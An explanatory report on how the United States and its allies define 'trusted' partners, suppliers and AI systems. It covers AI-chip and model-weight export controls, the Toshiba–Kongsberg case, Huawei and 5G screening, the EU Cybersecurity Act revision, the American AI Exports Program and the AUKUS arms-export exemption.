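# Protecting sensitive AI technologies through trusted digital systems: what "trusted" means in technology alliances

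## What is being protected, and what "trusted" can refer to

Governments that lead in a sensitive technology usually sell or share some of it abroad, but withhold it from certain states and companies. In artificial intelligence (AI), the United States and its allies describe the countries, companies and systems they favour as "trusted". A trusted partner is a country that an allied programme admits to easier access. A trusted digital system is a network, data centre or AI system that officials judge to have a supplier, operator and users free of a hostile state's control, in practice mostly China's. The word covers quite different judgments from one programme to the next, and officials do not always publish the test that a country or company has to pass.

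### Chips, weights and rented computing power

Advanced AI chips are the processors that train and run large AI models. US rules identify them mainly by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. Nvidia's H100 chip has a TPP of about 16,000. Because chips are goods, they can leak when a lawful buyer resells them or a front company orders them for someone who could not. Export officials call it diversion when a controlled item is lawfully exported and then passes to a user or country that had no right to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on civil goods and on dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cited credible reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries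 that the US controls did not cover.

A model is a program that runs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever the user enters. Before training, its output is close to meaningless. During training, an algorithm uses large amounts of data to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make some operations count for more than others. BIS noted that a model's architecture and supporting code are often public or open to reverse engineering, which may be far easier than training new weights. Whoever holds the weights therefore has most of the benefit of the training. Because weights are stored as a computer file, a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, and no one can recall the copy.

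BIS concluded that exporting advanced models, or the means to make them, raises the risk of theft or diversion even when the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls. Its 2025 rule, better known for sorting countries into tiers, added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Two days before exporters had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. A November 2026 rule then deleted the weights control, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The firms that train models are now mostly responsible for protecting their weights.

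Remote access lets a company use chips without having them shipped to it. A company in Shanghai, for example, can rent time on chips in a Malaysian data centre, send its data over the network and get a trained model back. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the agency that such a service fell outside BIS rules because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the customer. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips that they could not buy, including some in Southeast Asia, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The November 2026 rule brought large rentals under licence. The main record of a rental is in the data centre's customer files, so enforcement depends heavily on whether the operator knows who its customers are and who owns them.

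### How an export licence works

An export licence is a government's permission to send a given item to a given recipient for a stated use. If an American firm wants to sell AI servers to a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur, the firm is the exporter, and it first works out whether it needs a licence. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, the answer depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use.

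If the firm does need one, it names everyone in the transaction in its application. The Bureau of Industry and Security's definitions for applicants distinguish the purchaser, who makes the deal; the intermediate consignee, such as a freight forwarder, who takes possession along the way; the ultimate consignee, who receives the goods abroad; and the end user, who uses them. The company in Kuala Lumpur might be the purchaser, ultimate consignee and end user at once, or the purchaser might be a trading house and the end user a firm the exporter has never met.

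The exporter may also have to get an end-user statement from the foreign parties. On BIS's form, the *Statement of Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser*, they certify that the facts are true and undertake not to re-export or resell the goods except as the regulations or BIS's written approval allow. The regulation, published in the eCFR, the government's online code, as *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser*, requires the signer to be an official who knows the facts personally and has power over what happens to the goods. That official must promptly send a new statement if facts or intentions change. BIS routinely requires the statement only for certain major defence equipment, and otherwise decides case by case. China has its own end-user statement.

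Officials then review the application and may attach conditions to a licence. If the company in Kuala Lumpur later wants to send its servers on to Vietnam, that is a re-export, which may need its own authorisation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warns in its instructions that mentioning such a plan in the end-user statement does not authorise it. Some exports do not need case-by-case approval. A licence exception allows exporters who meet stated conditions to export without applying, and a validated end user is a company that BIS has cleared in advance to receive controlled items.

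The US can regulate a shipment from Malaysia to Vietnam if the goods are subject to the EAR, and BIS's *Part 734* sets out which goods are. An item of US origin stays subject to the EAR wherever it is. A foreign-made product generally falls under them too if controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent if it is going to a few destinations such as Iran. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item is also subject to the EAR if it derives directly from specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment does. For advanced AI chips, BIS applies that rule to every destination. A chip that an Asian factory makes with American-derived equipment can therefore be under US jurisdiction even if it has never been in the United States. BIS can then decide whether to require a licence, and it does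 not always require one.

Much of that decision depends on the Country Groups, which determine the licence exceptions an exporter can use. BIS's *Amendments to Country Groups for Russia and Yemen* says the groups sort countries by "relative risk and record of like-minded export controls". In the current table, BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*, the first four columns of Group A record membership of international export-control regimes, with a few members left out. Group B is a long general list whose members qualify for some exceptions. Group D sorts countries by type of concern (national security, nuclear, chemical and biological, missile), and its last column, D:5, lists countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. Group E lists state supporters of terrorism and countries under a unilateral embargo.

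Column A:5 matters most for AI. It lists the closest export-control partners, and exports to them qualify for the most generous exceptions. The neighbouring columns are headed with the name of a regime, but A:5 has no heading. The groups don't form a strict ranking, since Israel and Taiwan each appear in both A and D. Countries can also change groups, as when BIS moved Venezuela from Group B to D:1 in 2019 and the country lost several exceptions (Federal Register, 2019).

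### Who or what is trusted

Placing a country in A:5 expresses trust in it, but exports there can still need a licence. In July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates out of two Group D columns and into A:5. The same Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, kept the licence requirement for advanced chips going there unless every recipient was a government agency or a company that BIS had approved by name. Such a company is a trusted entity, and its standing depends more on its own record and ownership than on its country's standing.

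With a supplier, the buyer has to trust the seller. A government that lets a foreign firm build its telephone network has to worry about what that firm could do to the network years later. A facility can also be trusted. In 2024 BIS began clearing data centres as validated end users, subject to security conditions, but the November 2026 rule abolished that scheme. Finally, trust can apply to the user, the person or company that logs in. A secure data centre in a friendly country, run by a respectable operator, may still have a customer whose parent company is in Beijing. BIS therefore now expects exporters to keep records of a data centre's know-your-customer checks, which look into who its customers are and who owns them. A data centre that will not supply enough information raises a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets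 Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Trust, in all these cases, is an expectation that the other party will behave well, even when nobody is looking. An assurance is a promise to behave well, such as a signed end-user statement. Verification is evidence that the party has done so, such as an inspector finding the server in its rack. A signed statement proves only that somebody signed it, though it can be mistaken for verification. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS forms* page lists the end-user statement next to a delivery verification certificate, which foreign suppliers may ask American importers to provide so that a foreign government knows its strategic goods reached the United States. The certificate is better evidence than a promise, but it doesn't cover what happens to the goods after they arrive.

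### The Toshiba–Kongsberg affair

Western export controls during the Cold War combined trusted allies and signed assurances with almost no verification. From 1950 the Western allies coordinated these controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in Paris. By 1987 its 16 members were Japan and 15 NATO countries, including the United States. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes a body with no treaty, about a dozen employees and no sanctions for members that broke the rules. It could act only by unanimous agreement. Each government enforced the controls at home and decided for itself whether to bring a sale before the committee.

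In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation, Tekmashimport, looked for machines that could cut quieter submarine propellers. A spy ring in the US Navy had told Moscow that the Americans were tracking Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. Tekmashimport approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with a Moscow office, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, agreed to supply the numerical controllers, the computers that steer the cutting tools. CoCom's rules barred the sale to the Soviet bloc of machine tools with three or more independent axes. An axis is a direction of movement that the machine controls separately, and more axes allow it to cut more complicated curves.

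King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) sets what the firms shipped against what they told their governments:

| What went to Leningrad | What the paperwork described |
|---|---|
| Four nine-axis propeller milling machines, model MBP-110, each over 220 tonnes; $17.4 million (1981) | A permitted two-axis model, the TDP 70/110, for a civilian electricity project |
| Kongsberg NC-2000 controllers, with software for designing and making propellers | "Spare parts" and controls for a less capable machine, for a civilian site |
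| Four five-axis propeller milling machines; $10.7 million (1983) | Drilling machines |

The firms lied to get the licence, so strictly this was not diversion, which happens after export. Wrubel notes that they did little to hide the destination and did not route the exports through third countries. They lied only about capability and end use, and a modest check might have caught the lie about capability. The model on Toshiba Machine's application did not appear in the company's own sales brochures. No inspector at Japan's trade ministry, MITI, questioned it, and no official noticed that a different machine left the country. Wrubel cites a Japanese press report that a MITI staff member had written a memo on ways around the CoCom rules. Understaffing was part of the problem. Japan had 34 inspectors for CoCom rules and Norway had six officials for its whole licensing system, while the US Commerce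 Department's licensing office had 488.

Accounts differ on how the affair came to light. In one, Wako Koeki's Moscow manager demanded money for his silence and, when he did not get it, wrote to CoCom in December 1985. In the other, Pentagon officials pieced the sale together from a series of clues. In neither account did a licensing officer or a customs check uncover the sale. According to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, MITI's first inquiry failed because Toshiba Machine's executives all stuck to the same false story while employees burned documents in the factory furnaces. MITI sent in the police only after the press had the story in the spring of 1987, six years after the first contracts.

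Toshiba hired lawyers to investigate, and one of them told the Christian Science Monitor that the highest level of Toshiba Machine had knowingly authorised the sales. The lawyers also reported a motive. Toshiba Machine had refused a similar Soviet order in the mid-1970s, then saw a French competitor, Ratier-Forest, apparently fill it. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had also sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Of the governments that Norway asked for help, only West Germany's had cooperated. Officials in Norway's trade ministry had destroyed documents.

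Most of the punishments fell on firms. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, lengthened the maximum prison term for breaking CoCom rules from three years to five, and planned to increase its number of inspectors to 80. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and prosecuted its manager. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, although Wrubel found no evidence that the parent company had known. The United States declined to renew a distribution licence held by a Toshiba company, according to a declassified paper in the CIA's files (1987). Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn and pressed for a ban on the group's products.

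The Reagan administration opposed the sanctions bills. In a September 1987 statement, it said the real problem was the allies' national control systems (Reagan Library, 1987), which seems right given the evidence from the Norwegian inquiry. Washington had few other ways to respond, because its export laws did not cover Japanese sales of wholly foreign goods. Today, those laws would usually cover AI chips sold by a foreign factory, because the factory's equipment contains American technology.

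The harm the machines did is far less certain. King's College London puts the damage to the US Navy at between $1 billion and $100 billion, a range too wide to be of much use. Soviet designers were also making their own advances, and the French machines may have reached them first.

### Why today's programmes are small

CoCom's members disbanded it in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a broader forum for controls on arms and dual-use goods, succeeded it in 1996. Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia takes part, so Russia can block a new control that the allies want, including one aimed at Russia. CoCom also needed unanimity, but its members had a common adversary. The awkwardness of Russia's participation is visible in BIS's own table, where column A:1 lists Wassenaar's participants but a footnote excludes Russia, Malta and Ukraine.

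Governments that want to restrict AI chips, or the machines that make them, have therefore acted outside it. Some use their national control lists. Japan added advanced chipmaking equipment to its list in July 2023, and the Netherlands followed in September 2024. Others work in groups of chosen partners, such as Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI. A small group can agree without Russia's consent, but it has to decide which countries to include.

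## Trusted suppliers: from 5G networks to AI systems

Before the United States began deciding which countries could buy AI chips, it was urging its allies to screen the suppliers of their 5G networks, the fifth generation of mobile networks, which operators began to build around 2019. An operator that buys 5G equipment depends on the maker for years, because much of the network is software that the maker keeps updating. The largest maker in the world was Huawei, a company based in Shenzhen, China. According to Reuters' *Western allies agree 5G security guidelines, warn of outside influence* (2019), Washington was pressing allies to limit Huawei's role for fear that Beijing could use the company's equipment for spying, which Huawei denies.

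### Criteria for a supplier

In May 2019 officials and experts from 32 countries met in Prague, and the chair of the meeting published 20 non-binding recommendations as *The Prague Proposals* (2019). IT World Canada pointed out that the chair had only recognised the "existence of the following perspectives", which is much weaker than an agreement. Still, the text gave governments a common vocabulary. In the passages that SecurityWeek quoted, the chair advised governments to weigh the risk that a foreign state influences a supplier, looking at that state's "model of governance" and whether it has signed agreements on security and cybercrime. The chair also advised them to consider the rule of law, any misconduct by the supplier and its compliance with open standards. The chair wanted suppliers to be open about who owns and runs them and, the South China Morning Post reported, wanted buyers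 to be able to learn where components and software come from. The chair named no company, and the White House endorsed the text.

The European Union (EU) went into more detail in October 2019, when its member states published a joint risk assessment listing factors that make foreign interference with a supplier more likely. These included close links between the supplier and its government, laws with no democratic checks, the supplier's ownership, and the state's ability to apply pressure, for instance through the place of manufacture. The 5G toolbox of January 2020, a set of measures agreed by all member states, built on that list. According to the *Cybersecurity toolbox factsheet* (2022), its measure on suppliers requires governments to assess each supplier's risk profile and then restrict high-risk suppliers, or exclude them where necessary, for key assets. The European Commission gave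 the network core as an example of a key asset. The core identifies subscribers and routes their traffic, so controlling it is more useful to a spy than controlling a few antennas. Each government decides for itself which suppliers are high-risk.

The US Clean Network was blunter, beginning in April 2020 as a rule that barred 5G traffic entering and leaving American diplomatic missions from passing through equipment made by "untrusted" vendors. These included the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, on the ground that Chinese law obliges them to comply with directives of the Communist Party. In August 2020 the Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, extended the programme to carriers, app stores, apps, undersea cables and cloud services. The State Department had also asked CSIS, a Washington think tank, for a fuller test of whether suppliers can be trusted. The resulting *Criteria for Security and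 Trust in Telecommunications Networks and Services*, written by 25 experts from Asian, European and American companies and research centres, complements the Prague and EU texts and gives weight to whether a supplier's home country has independent courts.

A US government page, *Expanded Clean Network initiative safeguards data*, counted 53 "clean" countries and territories and 180 "clean" telecoms companies. Joining evidently required little commitment. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, and the historian Arthur Herman wrote that only eight countries had joined the American-led ban on Huawei's 5G equipment, while more than 90 had signed up with Huawei.

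### Huawei under the criteria

Huawei says its employees own it. On paper, a trade union committee holds about 99 per cent of the parent company on their behalf, and the founder, Ren Zhengfei, holds most of the rest. Critics reply that Chinese trade unions belong to a federation under the Communist Party, so the arrangement does not settle who controls the company. Huawei responds that the union is only a legal vehicle for the employees' shares and has no say in the business. Outsiders cannot easily check either account, which counts against Huawei on transparency of ownership.

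The main argument against Huawei is that Chinese law obliges it to obey the state. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Huawei commissioned a legal opinion that the law does not compel a manufacturer to plant hidden access in its products. Ren said that he would refuse such an order, and in 2019 the company's chairman offered to sign "no-spy" agreements with governments. These assurances are useful only if Huawei could keep them against its government's wishes. In a country with independent courts, a company can challenge an order and sometimes win. China's chief justice, Zhou Qiang, publicly rejected judicial independence in 2017 as an erroneous Western idea, so it is hard to see which institution would protect Huawei if it refused.

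This is an argument about what Beijing could make Huawei do, not evidence that the company has spied for it. The argument also applies to more companies than the people who make it tend to mention, because Western firms' subsidiaries in China have the same duty. Nokia, one of Huawei's two main European competitors, ran its Chinese business as a joint venture with a state-owned partner.

Huawei was more open about its products than most of its competitors, and this mattered in Britain. In 2010 the company opened a centre in Banbury, near Oxford, where security-cleared British staff examined the software and hardware it was selling to British operators. Huawei paid for the centre, and from 2014 an oversight board led by British officials published an annual report on the centre's work.

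The board's 2019 report found serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering. One product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, which makes it very hard to be sure that every known vulnerability has been fixed. More seriously, inspectors could not confirm that the source code Huawei showed them was the code used to build the software running in British networks. The board concluded that it could give only "limited assurance" about the risks to national security. Despite Washington's warnings, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority, did not believe that the defects came from Chinese state interference.

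Huawei can use these findings to point out that years of close inspection by a Western intelligence partner found carelessness but no planted back door, while its critics can argue that inspection proves little. A network runs on millions of lines of code, and a supplier can send an update after passing inspection. An attacker also doesn't need a planted flaw when there are so many accidental ones. It then matters who learns of those flaws first, and since 2021 Chinese rules have required companies to report newly discovered software vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within 48 hours. This is the best reason for judging a supplier by its home state. Inspectors can describe a product as it is on the day they see it, but the buyer is relying on the supplier's conduct for the next ten years, and the supplier's government may influence that conduct.

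In January 2020 Britain compromised by barring Huawei from the core of its 5G networks and capping its share of the rest at 35 per cent. In July it banned new purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. US sanctions prompted the reversal, rather than any new finding about Beijing. In May the United States had extended its foreign direct product rule to cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, and British officials judged that they could no longer vouch for products that Huawei would have to redesign around other parts.

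### From the toolbox to the Cybersecurity Act

EU governments applied the toolbox unevenly. In 2020 the European Commission reported that a few member states had restricted risky suppliers and many others were preparing to. In June 2023 it reported that 24 of the 27 states had passed or were preparing laws letting their authorities restrict suppliers, but only ten had used that power. It also said that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other suppliers. Even so, the same equipment could be unacceptable in Sweden, which excluded Huawei in 2020, and welcome in Hungary.

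In January 2026 the Commission proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act to replace this patchwork with EU law. The proposal would extend the approach of the 5G toolbox to supply chains for information and communications technology (ICT) in general, as eucrim's *Commission Proposes Reform of the Cybersecurity Act* explains. In explanatory notes quoted in TechInformed's *EU Cybersecurity Act revamp aims to phase out high-risk suppliers*, the Commission described the result as a framework for "trusted ICT supply chain security". The proposal would cover 18 sectors, including energy, according to TechRepublic's *EU's New Cybersecurity Act Could Ban High-Risk Suppliers*.

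The proposal turned on "non-technical risk", which Hogan Lovells' *EU Cybersecurity Act 2.0 proposal* defines as the likelihood that a foreign state could influence a supplier so as to disrupt services, compromise products or extract data. The mechanism had two stages:

- Under Article 100, the Commission could designate a whole country as a cybersecurity concern. The law firm CMS, in CMS's *The CSA2*, lists the main criteria: laws or practices that give the state early notice of vulnerabilities, a lack of legal remedies, and hostile hacking that the state supports or tolerates. The risk had to be "serious and structural", according to Mondaq's *European Commission announces new cybersecurity package*.
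- Under Article 104, manufacturers with links to such a country would generally become high-risk suppliers. A company could not escape by moving its headquarters, because the links included oversight by companies or nationals of the designated country. The Commission could also designate a supplier individually.

Operators would then have to remove the high-risk components from key assets within a set period. El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo* (September 2026) reported that the European Parliament had cut that period from the Commission's three years to two, while Spain wanted up to four.

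Member states deleted the country list from the draft in late November 2026, as Politico disclosed. They were worried about Chinese trade retaliation, and the Netherlands had asked in writing for the EU to take that risk into account, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΕΕ* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting. Beijing had called the clause blatant protectionism and threatened countermeasures. The China Council for the Promotion of International Trade, a business body, had asked instead for technology-neutral rules based on performance, according to Xinhua's *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs* (2026). Such rules would in effect judge a product without regard to its maker's home country.

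This is a smaller concession than it may seem. Regulators could still exclude individual companies and would still examine non-technical risks from foreign states in EU-wide assessments of each sector. Huawei's position under the draft is therefore much the same, except that no official has to declare China a threat. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who is working on the law, objected that the EU would lose geopolitical influence if it did not even name the states concerned, according to *Страны ЕС отказались от идеи объявлять целые государства киберугрозой* (2026), a Russian report. As of early December 2026, the EU had not yet passed the revised act.

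### What the American AI Exports Program requires

By 2020, the supplier test also covered cloud computing. One aim of the Clean Network, quoted in Converge Digest, was to keep Americans' personal data and companies' intellectual property off cloud systems that "foreign adversaries" could reach through Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Large AI models run on cloud systems, so extending the test to AI was a short step. The Emirati AI company G42 removed Chinese equipment from its systems to keep its American partners, and the members of Pax Silica now speak of "trusted information networks".

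The fullest statement of the test for AI is in the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025. In the 5G campaign, Washington warned other countries against certain suppliers. It still gives such warnings, but now it also recommends suppliers. In April 2026 the International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department's trade-promotion arm, quoted William Kimmitt, the department official in charge, as saying the aim was to deliver AI systems to "trusted partners around the world".

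The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets the rules for consortia of companies that apply with a package for sale abroad. A package must cover five layers: hardware and infrastructure, including chips, data-centre storage and cloud services; data pipelines; AI models; security; and applications for particular uses. The lead company must be American, with no foreign parent. The Commerce Department bars any member, subcontractor or local partner that is headquartered in a "country of concern", or that such a country or its nationals control through a majority stake. The law firm Simpson Thacher, in *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), reads the call as excluding Chinese companies and technologies.

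For foreign components the answer varies by layer:

| Layer | Provider from a country of concern | Provider from any other foreign country |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers, cloud services | Barred as a member, subcontractor or local partner; the applicant must disclose any products it supplies | Allowed, but it can be the largest provider only by exception; 51 per cent US content by value satisfies the content test |
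| Data, security, applications | Barred | Allowed |
| AI models | Barred, including open-weight models | The model's owner must be at least 51 per cent American, with exceptions |

The hardware requirement is looser than the others. Commerce asks applicants to disclose products from Chinese firms in that layer, which would be pointless if it had banned them all. A package can also win approval without meeting the 51 per cent figure, and meeting it doesn't guarantee approval. This flexibility is probably deliberate, because factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips and much of the value of an American server comes from abroad.

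Models get the strictest treatment. If a French laboratory publishes an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, an American company can include it in a package by taking charge of its deployment, security and support. No consortium can use an open-weight model from a Chinese laboratory such as DeepSeek, even if American engineers run it on American servers with no connection to China. The argument for excluding 5G suppliers because of their home state rested on the maker's continuing access to the equipment through updates. That argument is much weaker for a file that the maker can no longer reach. The remaining reasons are the worry that the developer trained hidden behaviour into the weights, which inspectors would find hard to rule out, and the commercial wish to sell American models.

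Applicants describe their security measures and the American standards they follow, and report their own ownership. Commerce does not say that it will inspect anything, and the call sets out no audit after approval and no procedure for withdrawing approval. The Commerce Secretary decides, after consulting other departments, whether a package serves the national interest. There is no fixed scoring, and CyberScoop noted how much latitude this leaves. The call does not define a trusted buyer, although the programme's website, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*, promises help with deals between the consortia and "trusted foreign buyers". Buyers remain subject to the ordinary export rules. Approval of a package speeds up the handling of licence applications but does not guarantee a licence.

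By July 2026 the International Trade Administration had received 78 applications. In November Commerce picked 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM (The Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*). By then the programme had been renamed the American SI Exports Program, for "Super Intelligence", and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was calling the United States the global leader in "trusted SI" (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) had argued in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government should use the programme as economic statecraft and not merely to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

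### Whether "trusted" means "ours"

Buyers can apply the same criteria to the American packages. Fudzilla's *Security proposals for 5G outlined* (2019) remarked that the Prague wording would fit Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, about as well as Huawei. American companies also have a legal duty to obey their government. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a warrant can demand data from an American provider wherever the provider stores it. In July 2020, three weeks before Pompeo extended the Clean Network, the EU's highest court struck down a transatlantic data agreement because US surveillance law gave Europeans no adequate legal remedy.

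Dependence also gives the United States power over supply. Britain had to rethink its 5G network in 2020 because of a change in American export rules, and the same rules now cover advanced AI chips everywhere. A hospital or ministry that runs on an American package needs American chips, model updates and cloud accounts for as long as it uses the system. When the Prague conference met again, its chair's statement, *The Prague Proposals* (2021), warned against dependence on a small number of telecoms suppliers or on "a single country", with no exception for friendly countries.

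The AI Exports Program gives the objection some support. If "trusted" meant only "free of a hostile state's control", a model from a French or South Korean company would qualify for sale anywhere. But under the call, a foreign company can own a closed model in a package only as a "National Champion Enterprise", an exception that Commerce grants case by case and only for sales in the company's home country. A French developer could supply the closed model for a package sold in France, but not for one sold in Germany. That distinction reflects industrial policy rather than security, and one stated aim of the executive order is to extend American leadership.

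Defenders of the American position reply that the two kinds of dependence differ in how far a company can resist its government's demands. Microsoft fought a US warrant for emails stored in Ireland and won on appeal in 2016, a case with no obvious parallel in China. Congress then settled the matter in the government's favour by passing the CLOUD Act, but it did so in public, and the act lets providers contest some demands. After the 2020 judgment, Washington set up a review court for European complaints, and the Commission accepted a new data agreement in 2023. The Prague criteria count such agreements in a supplier's favour. Allies also have less reason to expect the United States to sabotage their power grids than to expect China to do so.

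This answer deals well with spying and sabotage but poorly with supply, because courts can restrain a surveillance order but do little to stop an administration from lawfully changing its export policy, as happened when BIS dropped its 2025 framework. European governments seem to have reached the same conclusion. After a meeting of EU telecoms ministers in December 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said they agreed that Europe must reduce its dependence in computing, according to Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026). The same ministers settled their position on a band of satellite spectrum, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets path for satellite innovation to reshape emergency, military, rural services*. They would reserve one third for secure government communications through an operator under European control and another third for a new commercial entrant from the EU.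 American companies could compete for the remaining third.

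## AUKUS: licence-free exchange among three allies

Since September 2024 the United States has let companies in Australia and the United Kingdom receive most American military technology without a licence, once officials have vetted them. A consortium approved under the American AI Exports Program, by contrast, still needs export licences. Australia and the United Kingdom first had to change their laws so that Washington could certify that their export controls were comparable to its own. No country needs such a formal finding to be listed in column A:5.

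### Pillar II and the arms-export rules

The three countries announced the AUKUS pact on 15 September 2021. Under Pillar I, Australia is to get nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II is joint work on other advanced military technology, and Mondaq's *AUKUS* gives cyber, AI, quantum technologies and undersea systems as examples. The Australian Department of Defence's *Joint Statement from UK and Australia on the Australia-UK Ministerial Consultations (AUKMIN)* (2026) reports that an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft carried AUKUS-designed AI algorithms for the first time. The algorithms speed up the processing of data from sonobuoys, the floating sensors that aircraft drop to listen for submarines.

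In work like this, engineers in three countries constantly exchange software, data and advice, and American law treats each exchange as an export. The State Department controls military items through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which are separate from the Commerce Department's EAR. ITAR covers the hardware, technical data and "defence services" on the US Munitions List. An American engineer who explains a design to an Australian colleague on a video call may therefore need the State Department's approval. Advanced AI chips fall under Commerce, so the AUKUS exemption does not affect them. Commerce did propose easing its own licensing for the two allies in 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New AUKUS Defense Trade Exemption to Take Effect Sept. 1* (2024).

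### The comparability test

Congress already had a general test for exempting a country from arms-export licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026) explains that the President needs a binding agreement under which the country sets up export controls "at least comparable" to those of the United States, for intangible transfers as well as goods. Canada has an older exemption that does not depend on this test. The State Department cut it back in April 1999, citing unauthorised exports and re-exports of American arms technology, and widened it again in 2001 after Canada tightened its controls.

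Australia and Britain had defence trade treaties with Washington from 2012 and 2013, but the treaties left out some of the technology that AUKUS needs. In December 2023 Congress created a route for the two allies to receive an exemption from US export controls. The President had 120 days to determine whether their own controls were comparable, and once he certified that they were, the law obliged him to grant the exemption. The 120 days ran out in April 2024 without a certification (*Australian ITAR exemption to begin on 1 September*, Australian Defence Magazine, 2024). *When will AUKUS allies receive US export control exemptions?* (Harris, 2024) reported that the State Department had only given Congress an update. The department certified both countries on 15 August, and the exemption took effect on 1 September.

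Both allies had to change their rules to pass. Crowell & Moring's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Amendments to Implement the AUKUS Exemption* lists Australia's new controls on re-exports, services and "deemed exports", which are releases of technology to a foreigner inside the country. An Australian engineer who shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in Sydney may now need a permit, and doing so without a required permit is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Britain extended its existing F680 approval procedure. Since 16 August 2024, authorised users and other British companies that handle ITAR technology have needed an F680 before releasing that technology to any foreign entity, even within the UK. Both governments also waived their own licences for most exports to their AUKUS partners.

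These changes close some lawful ways for American technology to leak through an ally. Under them, two other governments now police contacts between their own residents and foreigners, partly because the United States required it. Australian universities objected that ordinary research could become a crime, and the Australian government added exceptions in response for fundamental research and for citizens of a list of friendly countries.

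### Who can use the exemption

The exemption is in section 126.7 of ITAR. As eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation* sets out, a transfer qualifies only on these conditions:

- It goes to, or stays within, the physical territory of the three countries.
- Every party is a US company registered with the State Department, a national government department of one of the three countries, or an authorised user on the State Department's list.
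- The item is not on the Excluded Technology List.
- The value stays below the thresholds at which the law used to require notice to Congress, and the deal does not involve making significant military equipment abroad.

Congress abolished the notice for exempt transfers in its defence act for 2026, but the value limit was still in the regulations in June 2026. The State Department had kept the limit in the final rule it issued on 30 December 2025, saying that the law required it (Federal Register, 2025).

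To become an authorised user, a British or Australian company signs a set of terms and conditions, which starts a review by the governments. It is unclear how deep the review goes. When a commenter on the rule asked whether the review included audits, certifications or supply-chain reviews, the department replied only that it was an intergovernmental vetting process, with more information on official websites. American companies need only have registered with the department and remain eligible for licences to use the exemption.

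A company can also be removed from the list without any announcement. When another commenter asked for public notice of removals, the department answered that exporters were responsible for checking the list. Some individuals are vetted too. An employee who is a citizen of Australia or Britain and also of another country needs a clearance equivalent to the American SECRET level or higher to receive classified items under a companion exemption.

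Exempt transfers produce less documentation than licensed ones. The exporter puts a standard statement on the shipping documents warning against unauthorised re-export. ITAR's general rules also require anyone using an exemption to record what went to whom, when, how and for what use, and to keep the record for five years. But for these transfers the department asks for no special markings and has dropped the non-transfer certificate, ITAR's counterpart to the end-user statement. Instead, each authorised user has given one standing promise that incorporates ITAR's rules on disclosing violations. If technology leaked, investigators would have to start from the companies' own files, because there would be no licence application to consult.

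American control continues after the transfer. A product that an Australian firm makes from technical data it received under the exemption remains subject to US re-export rules, and sending it to a fourth country requires US authorisation.

### The excluded list and an AI example

The most sensitive items, which are on the Excluded Technology List, need a licence whoever the recipient is. The list in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126* has nearly thirty entries, including the F-22 fighter, cluster munitions, some sonar systems, design know-how for crewed naval vessels, and many classified electronic-warfare items. It also includes most technology covered by the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among governments to limit the spread of missiles and large drones. Another entry covers anti-tamper features, which stop someone who captures a device from taking it apart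 to see how it works.

ITAR has no separate entry for AI. It controls an algorithm mainly according to the weapon or sensor it is used in, so the same pattern-recognition method may be shared without a licence as part of one system but need a licence as part of another.

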